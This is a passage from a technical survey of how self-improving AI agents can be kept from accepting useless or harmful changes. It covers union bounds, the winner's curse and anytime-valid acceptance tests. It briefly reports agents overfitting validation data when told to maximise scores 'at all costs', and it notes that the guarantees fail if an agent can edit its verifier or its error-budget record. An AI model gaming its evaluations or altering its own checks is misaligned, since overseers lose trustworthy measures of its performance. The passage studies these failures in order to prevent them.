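Suppose an agent has written 200 rules, all of them useless, for a task at which it succeeds half the time. If it tries each rule on five new episodes, a useless rule has a 1 in 32 chance of succeeding all five times, so about six of the 200 will have a perfect record. For the expense agent, which succeeds 60% of the time, about 16 of 200 useless rules would look perfect after five reports.

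A test that works well for one rule can therefore add many useless rules to an agent's memory when it is applied to many candidates. The 33-report test described earlier promotes a useless rule one time in twenty and a good rule four times in five. If 20 of the 200 candidates are good, the test will promote about 16 good rules and 9 useless ones. A test that requires nine successes in ten reports would promote about eight of each, so about half of the agent's new rules would be useless.

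Dividing one set of results into small groups has the same effect as testing many rules. Bob (2026), an AI agent that publishes a blog, gives an example in *When Your Quality Predictor Is Confidently Wrong*. It had graded 571 of its work sessions and split them by model, type of task, weekday, time of day and the result of the previous session, which left most groups with 10 to 30 sessions. From the group averages, it concluded that Opus was its second-worst model and that Thursdays were far better than other days. In a later check on 1,296 sessions, Opus was the best model and most of the Thursday advantage had gone. Some of the difference may reflect real changes in the work between the two sets of sessions. A company that asks whether a rule works for hotels, for taxis or on Mondays is also testing a new candidate each time, even if the wording of the rule stays the same.

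### Correcting for a fixed list of rules

The simplest correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of rules. To have at most a 5% chance of promoting any useless rule out of 200, the company must test each rule at an error rate of 0.025%. A rule that never fails then needs 17 successes in a row instead of 6. Detecting a rise from 60% to 80% takes about 105 reports per rule instead of 33, and detecting a rise from 60% to 70% takes about 440 instead of 140. Testing 200 rules instead of one therefore requires only about three times as many reports per rule.

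As in the earlier bound for competing explanations, the number of examples grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of candidates. That bound assumed feedback without errors, but a similar one covers success rates that depend partly on luck. Suppose the company wants its estimate of every rule's success rate to be accurate to within a margin ε. If it tests one rule on n independent episodes, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the observed rate p̂ misses the true rate p by ε or more:

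P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

With M rules, the chance that at least one estimate misses by that much is no greater than the sum of the separate chances, 2Me^(−2nε²). This step, known as a union bound, is valid even if the company tests all the rules on the same tasks. Keeping the sum at or below δ requires

n ≥ ln(2M/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the company needs 185 trials to test one rule, 450 per rule to test 200 rules, and 876 per rule to test a million. Every tenfold increase in the number of rules adds about 115 trials per rule, but halving the margin to 0.05 raises the requirement for 200 rules from 450 to about 1,800 per rule.

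The formula is conservative because it holds for any success rate. The usual normal approximation gives about 96 trials for one rule and 335 for each of 200. The total number of episodes grows faster than n. The 200 rules can share 450 tasks, but the agent still has to attempt each task with each rule, which takes 90,000 episodes.

### When the scores shape the next rule

The number of examples needed grows this slowly only if the company fixes its list of rules before seeing any results. In practice, developers often score every candidate on the same collection of tasks, called a selection set, to decide which to keep. An agent proposes a rule, sees its score, and writes the next rule in response. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) point out in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that correcting for many tests is easy when the candidates don't depend on the data,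 but the usual corrections no longer apply once earlier results influence the choice of candidates.

M has to count every rule the agent would have written if the scores had been different, because the union bound must cover those rules even if nobody tested them. Suppose the agent scores 200 rules separately and then builds a memory from the ones that did well. The memory could be any of 2^200 combinations, and covering all of them at the same margin and confidence takes 7,116 tasks instead of 450.

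Dwork and colleagues illustrate the danger with a simulation that the statistician David Freedman published in 1983. Freedman generated variables unrelated to an outcome, selected the ones that appeared related by chance, and tested them on the same data. The results were statistically significant even though no real relationships existed. An agent makes the same mistake when it merges the rules that scored best by chance on a selection set and then scores the result on that same set.

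The number of possible free-text rules is enormous, but it is finite if the rules have a maximum length. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) replaces ln M with (B + 1) ln|V|, where B is the maximum number of tokens in a rule and |V| is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, about 12,300 tasks would be enough for any rule of up to 20 tokens, however the agent arrived at it. This is far more than necessary, since nearly all strings of that length are nonsense that no agent would write.

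Developers can also limit what the agent learns from the selection set. In one experiment, Bertran and colleagues told an agent only whether each new candidate beat the best one so far. With at most 50 candidates and seven improvements, counting the first candidate as one, there are about 14 million possible sequences of feedback up to the seventh improvement. A margin of 0.1 that holds across all of these sequences requires about 1,100 tasks. Agents given only this feedback found models as good as those found by agents that saw the full scores.

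Reusing a selection set often does less damage than these bounds allow. Bertran and colleagues suggest this is because successful approaches can be described in so few tokens that they can't contain much information about the set's quirks. They had Claude Opus agents develop machine-learning models for eight datasets, then summarised each winning approach in at most 32 or 64 tokens. A new agent that saw only the summary and the training data largely matched the original performance, even at 32 tokens. When the researchers instead gave agents direct access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on held-out data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Those gains disappeared when a new agent worked from a short summary.

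A single rule about receipts is short enough to benefit from this protection. A memory with 200 rules may be thousands of tokens long, and a memory that long can overfit the selection set. The experiments also used selection sets with thousands of examples, far more than most developers have for an agent.

In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) separate three ways a search can promote useless changes. It can pick the luckiest of several candidates in one round, it can run so many rounds that a useless change eventually passes a test by chance, and it can adapt later candidates to earlier results. Using new tasks in every round would prevent only the third problem. To measure how often useless changes are promoted, they let a Qwen model propose up to eight changes to a forest-type classifier in each of 200 rounds, and promoted the change with the largest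 gain on the selection set.

Over 30 runs with 2,000 selection tasks, 75 of about 390 promotions brought no improvement on 50,000 held-out examples. With 10,000 selection tasks, 71 of about 430 brought none. The larger set hardly reduced the number of false promotions because the search accepted any gain above zero. The mistakes did little harm, though, and the final classifiers improved by about 7 percentage points with either set.

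Dividing the error rate by the number of comparisons eliminated false promotions in both cases, even though adaptation breaks that method's guarantee. The lack of any margin therefore seems to have mattered more than adaptation in this experiment. With the smaller set, however, the correction limited the average improvement to 2.35 points.

### When the list has no end

Some families of rules are infinite. "Ask for approval if a claim exceeds $X" is a different rule for every value of X, so ln M is infinite and the union bound is useless. Learning theorists measure the capacity of such a family instead, usually by its VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases for which the family can produce every possible combination of yes and no answers.

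The approval rule has a VC dimension of 1. Changing X can change the answer for any single claim, but no value of X requires approval for a $40 claim and not for a $90 one. A rule with both a lower and an upper limit has a dimension of 2. If the agent can add any number of exceptions for individual claims, the dimension is infinite, because the agent can memorise the right answer for every claim it has seen.

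Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, apply this idea to learners that modify themselves. If everything the learner could turn itself into belongs to a family with capacity K, the number of selection tasks it needs grows in proportion to

(K + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

The formula leaves out a constant factor, so it gives ratios rather than exact numbers of tasks. At 95% confidence, raising the capacity from 1 to 20 requires almost six times as many tasks. If the capacity is infinite, no number of tasks guarantees learning for every possible mix of cases.

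A learner can pass that limit through changes that each look reasonable. Wang and colleagues describe a learner that fits curves to data and may add a bend whenever this improves its utility. An extra bend never makes the best fit to past data worse, so a learner that also gains utility from flexibility will keep adding bends. An expense agent that adds an exception after every rejected report would behave similarly.

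Their remedy is to accept a change only if it belongs to a family whose capacity the developers limited in advance and lowers the error on the selection set by at least 2ε + τ. The 2ε allows for errors in the scores of both the old and the new version, and τ is the smallest real improvement worth having. With a margin ε of 0.1, the error would have to fall by more than 20 percentage points. Developers may then reuse the selection set as often as they like, provided they don't use it to adjust the family or the thresholds. They also have to stop the learner from changing the conditions.

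This is a worst-case guarantee, and it assumes that all tasks come independently from one unchanging mix. Wang and colleagues say that finding a practical measure of capacity for real agents is an open problem. If an agent's memory is made of text, developers can at least limit the number of rules, their length and their exceptions.

### Why the winning score is too high

Most self-improving agents use a simpler procedure called keep-if-better. It scores a few candidates on the selection set and accepts the best one if it scores higher than the current version. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) models how much the measured progress exceeds the real progress under this procedure. The term "winner's curse" comes from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the highest-scoring candidate is often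 one that got lucky.

In their model, each candidate's measured gain is the sum of its true effect, an error that it shares with the other candidates, and an error of its own. The shared error arises because all candidates face the same current version on the same tasks. On a fresh selection set it averages zero. The best-scoring candidate's gain is then too high by an average of

κ × e² / √(s² + e²)

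Here, s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true effects and e is the standard deviation of their individual errors. The factor κ grows with the number of candidates, from 1.03 for four candidates to 1.77 for sixteen.

Suppose the expense agent proposes four rules whose true effects vary by 5 percentage points, and it measures each on 16 reports with an error of 8 points. The measured gain of the best-scoring rule will be about 7 points too high on average. With 16 candidate rules, it will be 12 points too high. With four rules and 256 reports, the error falls to 2 points and the best-scoring rule's gain is less than 1 point too high. The share of that rule's lead over the average candidate that is real is s²/(s² + e²), where s is the variation in true effects and e is the measurement error. This share is 28% with 16 reports and 86% with 256.

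Accepting only rules with measured gains above zero makes the problem worse when most candidate rules are harmful. Suppose a rule truly lowers the success rate by 10 points and the standard error of the measurement is also 10 points. The rule has a 16% chance of appearing to help, and when it does, it appears to raise the success rate by about 5 points on average.

Hu and Tang had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions after seeing four of their failures, much as an agent writes rules. They scored every rewrite on 600 held-out tasks. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current version, depending on the model and the task.

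### What larger selection sets achieved

Hu and Tang then ran a study with hypotheses and tests fixed in advance. They used two sizes of Qwen2.5 model and three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Each run lasted 20 rounds, with up to four candidates per round, and used the same selection set throughout. The table gives averages over eight runs, in percentage points.

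| Model and task | Final score above held-out accuracy, 16 tasks | Same, 256 tasks | True gain, 16 tasks | True gain, 256 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

With 16 selection tasks, the final selection score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The reduction was statistically significant on every dataset except Banking77, where it fell just short of significance. In the 16-task runs on Banking77, selection scores rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly.

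A larger set of tasks made the scores more accurate in every setting but produced better instructions only on TREC. The small difference on GSM8K could easily be chance. Better measurement helps an agent choose among its proposals, but few of the proposals on GSM8K and Banking77 seem to have been good. Even with 256 tasks, 12 of the 21 changes accepted on Banking77 lowered held-out accuracy, though only two lowered it by 1.8 points or more.

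Reusing the selection set let the overstatement build up. With 16 tasks, the current version's score was too high by an average of 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 points in the last ten, after allowing for luck in the starting instruction's score. The model predicted that changes accepted in the first round would overstate their gains by an average of 9.0 points, close to the actual 9.1, but its predictions for individual tasks were off by several points.

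Using new tasks in every round didn't help in the one setting where Hu and Tang tried it. The agent accepted twice as many changes as it did with a reused set, but its true gain was 14.4 points rather than 21.3. A possible reason is that with a reused set, later candidates must beat any lucky score already accepted, which blocks some harmful changes. Fresh tasks remove that protection. The comparison is weak evidence against fresh tasks, because it had only three runs of each kind and the runs with fresh tasks also had fewer valid candidates per round.

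### Good starting points and prompt optimisers

The gains on TREC came from very poor starting instructions. A company's agent will usually start from something better, so Hu and Tang repeated the experiment with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, and a competent instruction. They also tested two programs that developers use to improve prompts. GEPA repeatedly rewrites an instruction based on failed attempts and returns the version with the best selection score. MIPROv2 proposes a set of instructions, then searches among them. The table compares the gain on the selection set with the true gain on held-out tasks, in percentage points.

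| Method and task | Reported gain, 16 tasks | True gain, 16 tasks | Reported gain, 256 tasks | True gain, 256 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-if-better from a competent start, TREC | 14.8 | −1.5 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Keep-if-better from a competent start, Banking77 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| GEPA, TREC | 45.0 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
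| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

When it began from a competent start, keep-if-better with 16 tasks showed gains of more than 11 points but produced almost no real improvement. Hu and Tang added half of these runs after seeing the first results, so they treat the combined figures as exploratory. GEPA's selection scores were also far too high with 16 tasks, but its published results come from separate test sets, so this doesn't cast doubt on them.

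The two optimisers responded differently to a larger selection set. MIPROv2 chose from almost the same instructions in both cases, and on TREC the larger set doubled its true gain by helping it choose better. GEPA's true gain did not increase. Hu and Tang gave it 2,250 evaluations in both cases, so scoring each candidate on more tasks left it fewer candidates to try. It collected 91 versions with 16 selection tasks and only 9 with 256. When the budget is limited, a developer has to weigh better measurements against a wider search. A small selection set can be a reasonable choice as long as the developer doesn't trust its scores as estimates of the true gain.

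### Checking the result on other tasks

A developer can measure how much an agent has improved by scoring only the starting version and the current one on held-out tasks. This is a single comparison, no matter how many candidates were tested earlier, so the sample sizes for testing one rule apply.

Hu and Tang tried this with 64 tasks. The check took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 that a run with 16 selection tasks uses to score candidates. It removed the average bias of 10.8 points in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. But the average true gain in those runs was only 6.2 points, so a single check of this size often can't show whether the agent has improved. Doubling the check to 128 tasks reduced the error to 4.4 points, and Hu and Tang estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred tasks.

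The check works only while its tasks are not used to select a version. If the company rejects a version because of a poor result and asks the agent to try again, those tasks have become part of the selection set, and the company will eventually need new ones.

*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent that edits itself overnight and uses reserved tasks in this way. On the fourth night, its tests showed a rise in completed tasks, but the rise never exceeded two standard errors and the reserved tasks did not confirm it. The agent withdrew the edit, saying it had fitted the edit to the tasks it was tuning on.

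## Can statistical tests keep bad changes out?

Keep-if-better accepts a change that succeeds on even one more task than the current version. A developer could instead require stronger evidence that the change helps. The sample sizes given earlier for testing one rule assume a number of tasks fixed in advance, but an agent that continually tests changes has good reason to stop a test early. Most of its proposals are bad, and a few are so good that a handful of tasks would be enough to show it.

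Checking an ordinary test as results arrive, and stopping once it shows a difference, raises the false positive rate. If someone runs a test with a 5% error rate at five equally spaced points, at least one of the five will show a nonexistent difference about 14% of the time. With an anytime-valid test, the developer can check after every task and stop at any moment, and the error rate stays below the chosen limit. *PACE* (Shawn, 2026) applies such a test to the changes an agent proposes to its own instructions.

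### Betting on the tasks where two versions differ

PACE runs the current version and the changed version on the same tasks. It ignores tasks that both get right or both get wrong, because those don't show which version is better. Each remaining task is a win if only the changed version succeeded and a loss if only the current one did. If the change makes no difference, wins and losses are equally likely.

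The test then bets on the new version. It starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes half of whatever it has on a win at each task where the versions differ. A win multiplies its wealth by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5, so after w wins and l losses the wealth is

W = 1.5^w × 0.5^l

PACE accepts the change as soon as the wealth W reaches 20, and rejects it if the tasks run out first. Eight straight wins are enough, since they bring W to 25.6, while seven bring it only to 17.1. With three losses, the change needs thirteen wins, which bring W to 24.3, because twelve bring it only to 16.2.

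The threshold of 20 comes from the 5% error rate. When a change is useless, the betting is a fair game, because each bet multiplies the wealth by (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1 on average. If the wealth had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, a gambler who always stopped there would finish with more than 1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. The chance of accepting a useless change is therefore at most 5%, however often the developer checks. This result is called Ville's inequality.

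This guarantee applies to each change separately. An agent that tests 200 useless changes could still accept up to ten of them on average. The proof also assumes that the bets are fair given everything that happened before, which is doubtful if the agent wrote its latest change after seeing results on the same tasks. Shawn's agents reused one selection set throughout each run, and Shawn treats the effect of this reuse as a question for experiment, not one the theorem covers.

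The size of the bet determines which improvements PACE can detect. If it stakes half its wealth on each bet, that wealth grows in the long run only if the new version wins more than about 63% of the bets. Suppose a rule for the expense agent raises the success rate from 60% to 80% by winning on 25% of reports and losing on 5%. The rule wins 83% of the bets, so PACE will accept it after about 50 reports on average.

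The rule that raised success from 60% to 65% in the earlier paired test wins 62.5% of the bets, just too few for the wealth to grow. With 630 reports, the ordinary paired test had an 80% chance of detecting it, but PACE would have only about an even chance. Staking a quarter of the wealth would raise that to roughly three in four, but PACE would then need 14 straight wins instead of 8 to accept an obvious improvement.

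### How often PACE accepted bad changes

Shawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models that solved school mathematics problems while another model proposed edits to their instructions. Each decision to accept or reject an edit used a selection set of 40 problems. Shawn then scored every accepted edit on 120 held-out problems and counted it as a false acceptance if accuracy on those problems did not rise.

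In the first experiment, Shawn planted a harmful instruction whose removal would produce a very large gain. Each method was run five times with each of two models. Keep-if-better accepted about three changes per run, and 42% of these were false acceptances with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 30% with the 3-billion-parameter model. PACE accepted one change per run, the removal of the planted instruction. Both methods raised the smaller model's accuracy by 57 percentage points. With the larger model, PACE gained 74 points and keep-if-better gained 54, but keep-if-better's results varied so much between runs that the difference could be chance. PACE also used about 18% fewer evaluations because it stopped early.

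A gain of that size is easy to detect, and an ordinary paired test with a fixed number of problems did just as well. When Shawn planted a milder instruction, PACE gained 14 points and keep-if-better gained 18, although 17% of the changes keep-if-better accepted were harmful.

In the second experiment, there was no large improvement to find, and the agent's answers varied from run to run. Keep-if-better accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them were false acceptances, depending on the model. PACE accepted about one change in three runs with each of the two smaller models and none with the largest. Keep-if-better's changes lowered the accuracy of the smallest model, which has 0.5 billion parameters, by 4.9 points but did not harm the largest. Shawn got similar results on a second set of arithmetic problems and on multiple-choice science questions.

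The percentages of false acceptances are only approximate. If two versions disagree on 20% of problems, a score difference measured on 120 problems has a standard error of about 4 points, so the check would often label a real one-point improvement as false. It is much clearer that keep-if-better repeatedly changed the agent when there was little to gain. Any of the tests Shawn tried was enough to stop these repeated changes.

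### One error budget for a whole run

A developer may want a guarantee for the whole run, especially if the agent will keep improving itself for months. In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after it has proved that the rewrite will be useful. Such proofs are seldom available when people can judge a system only by noisy results. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test and limits the chance that the system *ever* accepts a change that doesn't improve it.

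They do this by dividing one error budget, δ, among all the tests in a run. The k-th test may use an error rate of

α_k = δ / [k(k + 1)]

With a budget of 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. These shares never add up to more than 5%, however many tests are run, because 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1) and most of the terms cancel when added. After ten tests, the shares add up to about 4.5%.

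A smaller error rate raises the threshold, because the wealth has to reach 1/α_k. With PACE's bets, the first test would require 10 straight wins, the tenth 19 and the hundredth 31. The requirement rises slowly, but it makes modest improvements much less likely to be accepted. Wu and colleagues consider a change that wins 55% of its comparisons, with a test that can use up to 512 of them. They calculate that the test has a 29% chance of accepting the change at an ordinary 5% error rate, and less than a 5% chance at the tenth test's error rate.

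The guarantee also requires that the system fix each candidate before drawing the evidence used to judge it, and that it be unable to edit the verifier or the record of how much budget it has used. Rejected candidates also use up budget, so the method first puts proposals through a quick screen and tests only the promising ones. It can mix several bet sizes in one test, so nobody has to guess in advance how large the improvement will be.

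In one simulation, a program estimated the area under a curve and chose how finely to divide it. Over 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each, accepting every change that passed an eight-task screening led to at least one false acceptance in 76.5% of runs. The Statistical Gödel Machine made no false acceptances and finished with a slightly higher success rate (77.7% against 75.8%), but it used about nine times as many comparisons. An ordinary 5% limit on each test also produced no false acceptances, with slightly fewer comparisons than the Statistical Gödel Machine.

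The run-wide budget did help in other simulations, which mixed helpful, harmful and useless changes. It cut the share of runs with any false acceptance from 3–4% to 0.2% or less. But nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes with no effect, and the system ended with lower performance in all four settings because it had missed more improvements. In one setting, it accepted 6% fewer helpful changes and used 20% more comparisons. A developer who doesn't mind a few useless edits therefore gains little from the budget.

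Wu and colleagues also tested two changes to a real image classifier. The system accepted the first, which won 3,941 comparisons and lost 954. It rejected the second, which had scored 0.4 points better in development but won 401 comparisons and lost 405. This shows that the procedure works on a real model, but two tests are too few to measure how often it would make a mistake over a long run.

### Losses that the average hides

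PACE and the Statistical Gödel Machine both judge a change by its average effect. The average can rise while one kind of task gets much worse. An expense agent might handle taxi receipts better after a change and start mishandling hotel bills. Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, add a separate check for each category of task. A change must satisfy two conditions:

average(new) − average(current) ≥ τ

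score_c(new) ≥ a_c − η, for every category c

Here τ is the margin, the smallest rise in the average that counts as an improvement. The tolerance, η, is how far a category's score may fall below its comparison point, a_c, which Hamm and Zhang call its anchor. If the anchor is the current version's score, a category can get slightly worse with each accepted change, and these losses can add up.

Suppose the expense agent handles only hotels and taxis, the margin is 1 point and the tolerance is 5. A change lowers the success rate on hotels by 5 points and raises it on taxis by 7, so the average rises by 1 point and the change passes. A second change with the same effects also passes, because the test now compares the hotel rate with its new, lower level. After 14 such changes, each within the tolerance, the success rate has risen by 98 points on taxis and fallen by 70 on hotels.

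With the starting version as the anchor, the first change would pass and the second would fail. Hamm and Zhang also consider a stricter anchor, the best score each category has reached so far. They prove that either anchor limits the total loss over a run to the tolerance plus twice the largest error in the measured scores. With six categories and 100 tasks in each, their formula allows for an error of about 18 points at 95% confidence in a single decision, so a tolerance of 5 points guarantees only that no category loses more than about 40 points.

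In practice the losses were much smaller. Hamm and Zhang had Qwen3-4B rewrite its own instructions for six categories of mathematics problem. They chose these categories because improvements in one often harmed another. Each run had 50 decisions. Keep-if-better used a fixed selection set of 200 problems per category, and the other methods drew 100 new ones for each decision. The table counts a category as lost if its held-out score ever fell more than 20 points below its starting score.

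| Anchor for each category | Runs that lost a category | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|
| None (keep-if-better) | 7 of 15 | 44 |
| None, but with a margin | 6 of 15 | 40 |
| Current version | 0 of 15 | 34 |
| Starting version | 0 of 15 | 37 |
| Best score so far | 0 of 15 | 34 |

Thirteen of the 30 runs without an anchor lost a category, compared with none of the 30 that used the starting version or the best score so far as an anchor. In one run, a single change raised the average from 39% to 61% while accuracy on geometry fell from 29% to 8%. All 13 runs had recovered by the end, so a developer who tested only the final version would have missed the losses, but people using the agent before then would have had the bad versions.

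The current version did equally well as an anchor here, but these runs accepted only about four changes each, too few for losses to build up. In simulations of 300 decisions where most changes helped some categories and hurt others, between 20% and 58% of runs with the current version as the anchor lost a category. Fewer than 1% did with either of the other two anchors. But using the starting version as the anchor also reduced the average gain in those simulations by 13 to 20 points compared with keep-if-better.

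The margin solves a different problem, which is that changes to good instructions can make them worse. When Hamm and Zhang started from instructions that were already good, 54 of the 120 changes accepted without a margin brought no improvement, and in seven of ten runs the average fell by more than 2 points at some stage. A margin of one standard error prevented these falls and reduced the final gain only slightly, from 3.7 points to 3.4. Doubling the margin reduced the gain to 1.3 points.

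### Getting by with fewer tasks

Strict guarantees require more data than most developers have. In Hamm and Zhang's simulations, a guarantee that covered each category separately and also ruled out any fall in the average required thousands of tasks per category. With 100 tasks per category, the simulations accepted only one change in 18,000 runs.

TRUST, the method in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026), needs less data because its guarantee is weaker. It limits the expected share of accepted changes that are seriously harmful, rather than trying to prevent every false acceptance. In its main experiments, the limit was 30%, and a change counted as seriously harmful if it lowered performance by at least 10 points. Each acceptance also makes the next test less strict, because one mistake among ten acceptances is a smaller share than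 one among two. Smaller losses are allowed, and Hamm and Zhang point out that these can add up over a run.

TRUST draws tasks repeatedly from the same pool, and it requires more evidence from a task when the agent is more likely to have been tested on it already. There is no established way to calculate the size of this correction from the data, so the developer has to choose it, and the guarantee fails if the correction is too small.

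The results were much better than the guarantee required. Across three benchmarks and two recent models, with 200 tasks for making decisions and 300 held out, an average of 2.8% of the changes TRUST accepted brought no improvement, compared with 45.6% for keep-if-better. Two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine accepted three changes between them in 60 runs. The version that accepted all three used a formula that allows for the worst possible variation in scores. Under a formula of this kind in Wu and colleagues' paper, the first change tested on 200 tasks must show a gain of more than 19 points. The other version, which used a formula that accounts for how much the scores actually vary, accepted none.

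In *Pay Once, Certify Every Round*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe BranchCert, which reduces the number of evaluations without making the test less strict. An agent often proposes several changes at once, all of which have to beat the same current version. A test that takes them one by one may run the current version again for each. BranchCert runs it at most once per task and uses that score for every comparison. It goes through the tasks in random order and drops each candidate as soon as the evidence against it is strong enough. It stops when one candidate has passed or none remains.

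BranchCert also uses scores from earlier rounds to predict how the versions will differ on each task, then bets only on the errors in those predictions. Bad predictions make the test slower but no less reliable. In six recorded runs of eight rounds, each round had eight candidates, 3,000 tasks and 27,000 possible scores. BranchCert needed 19.4% of the scores on average and never gave a wrong verdict. That is still more than 5,000 evaluations per round, and each verdict covers only those 3,000 tasks.

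The saving lets an agent try more changes. BranchCert completed twelve rounds on a budget that allowed only four with complete scoring. Its final instructions raised accuracy on held-out mathematics problems by 11.2 points, compared with 5.3 for complete scoring. With only three runs of each, the difference is barely statistically significant. Another method tested changes on three mathematics problems and a similarly small set of general-knowledge questions before accepting them. It needed far less scoring per decision, but 18 of the 22 changes it accepted failed to meet the required standard, and its agents finished slightly less accurate at mathematics than they began.

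### When strict tests lose more than they save

In their pre-planned study, Hu and Tang also tested whether stricter acceptance rules lead to better agents, comparing keep-if-better with three alternatives over whole runs. McNemar's test accepts the best candidate only if its wins outnumber its losses by more than chance would explain, at a 5% error rate. Select-then-confirm picks a candidate using half of the selection set and accepts it only if it also beats the current version on the other half. The Bayesian rule discounts each measured gain according to how often changes had helped in earlier trial runs. The comparison did not include PACE.

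The table gives the average gain in held-out accuracy, in percentage points, over eight runs with 16 selection tasks. The last row gives the total number of accepted changes across all four settings and how many of them lowered held-out accuracy.

| Model and task | Keep-if-better | McNemar | Select-then-confirm | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 6.3 | 15.8 | 12.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 11.5 |
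| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 | 0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | −4.3 |
| Harmful changes accepted | 19 of 69 | 0 of 3 | 5 of 31 | 15 of 50 |

McNemar's test accepted no harmful changes, but it accepted only three changes in 32 runs. On TREC, where the task is to sort questions by type, it missed real improvements of 7 and 12 points. The other two methods finished an average of 1.6 and 2.1 points behind keep-if-better. Those gaps could be due to chance, but the results suggest that any benefit from the Bayesian rule is probably small.

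Sixteen tasks are too few for a strict test. McNemar's test needs at least five wins and no losses to accept a change, but two versions that disagree on a fifth of tasks will differ on only about three of the sixteen. PACE would need eight straight wins, so it would probably have accepted even fewer changes. With 64 selection tasks, McNemar's test came within 4 and 6 points of keep-if-better on TREC. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored almost 4 points higher, although that difference could be due to chance.

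Hu and Tang found that calibrated thresholds improved single decisions on new tasks, mainly by accepting fewer changes. The benefit didn't carry over to whole runs that reused a selection set. This may be partly because reusing a set already makes keep-if-better stricter, as described earlier.

### Preventing harm or maximising gain

The two studies gave their agents different opportunities to improve, which may explain why these results seem to contradict Shawn's. Shawn's agents had either one enormous improvement to find, which any test would detect, or almost nothing to find, in which case rejecting every change was the right policy. Hu and Tang's agents began with a one-sentence instruction that was easy to improve. On TREC they could make several moderate gains, and a strict test with 16 tasks missed most of them.

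The studies also differ on how much harm keep-if-better does. Hu and Tang saw accuracy fall on Banking77 in some early runs, as Shawn had with the smallest model, but the loss did not recur in their main study. Their models gave nearly the same answers every time, so scores were less noisy than in Shawn's second experiment. Shawn also counted changes with no effect as false acceptances, whereas Hu and Tang counted only changes that lowered the held-out score.

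The TRUST experiments compared keep-if-better and PACE directly, using newer models, more tasks and changes to an agent's memory and workflow as well as its instructions. Keep-if-better gained more than PACE in four of six settings. The average gain was 23.6 points for keep-if-better, 22.4 for PACE and 24.8 for TRUST. With five runs per setting, these differences don't establish which method gives the best final performance. However, keep-if-better fell an average of 5 points from an earlier peak at some point during a run, compared with 0.05 for TRUST.

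If an agent improves itself overnight and the developer releases only the final version, a bad change along the way matters little. Keep-if-better with a few hundred selection tasks may be good enough, provided that someone checks the final version on held-out tasks before release. If every accepted version is used immediately on real expense claims, each harmful change costs money until it is replaced, and it makes sense to give up some improvement for an anytime-valid test and a fixed anchor for each category.

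An acceptance test can't supply improvements the agent never proposes. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, notes that such tests can only select from what the underlying model can already do, which may be why none of the methods gained much on Banking77. The tests also protect only what the tasks measure. Suppose the expense agent has two rules that each stop it from submitting a claim twice. Deleting one changes no score, so a test that rejects only changes proven harmful would allow the deletion, leaving the agent with no backup if the other rule failed.

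## Why do well-supported rules fail on new tasks?

A rule with high support made IBM's agent fail a task that it had passed without any rules. The rule, learned from many practice episodes on AppWorld, was to keep requesting pages of a list until one had fewer items than the page limit. This works only if the agent has the right limit. The agent assumed it was 20, but the application's default was 5. The first page had 5 items, so the agent treated it as the last page and missed the others.

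Jayaram and colleagues reworded the rule so that the agent sets a page limit itself and continues until a page comes back empty, which means a wrong guess about the default limit no longer matters. The agent passed the task again, and its success rate on the hardest tasks rose from 66.7% to 73.0%, though that is only about four tasks and could be chance. Support only counts how often a rule recurs, so ten more episodes that produced the original wording would have raised the rule's support without revealing the mistake.

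### How rules cause failures

*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) collected 355 cases in which an agent failed a task with memory after solving it in all three attempts without memory. The cases covered five ways of building a memory and tasks such as household chores, crafting and customer service. A language model compared each failed attempt with a successful one, found where they diverged, and assigned a cause for the failure.

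| Cause of the failure | Cases |
|---|---|
| The rule was wrong | 70 |
| The rule was sound but did not cover the task | 41 |
| The rule covered the task, but the agent misread or stretched it | 45 |
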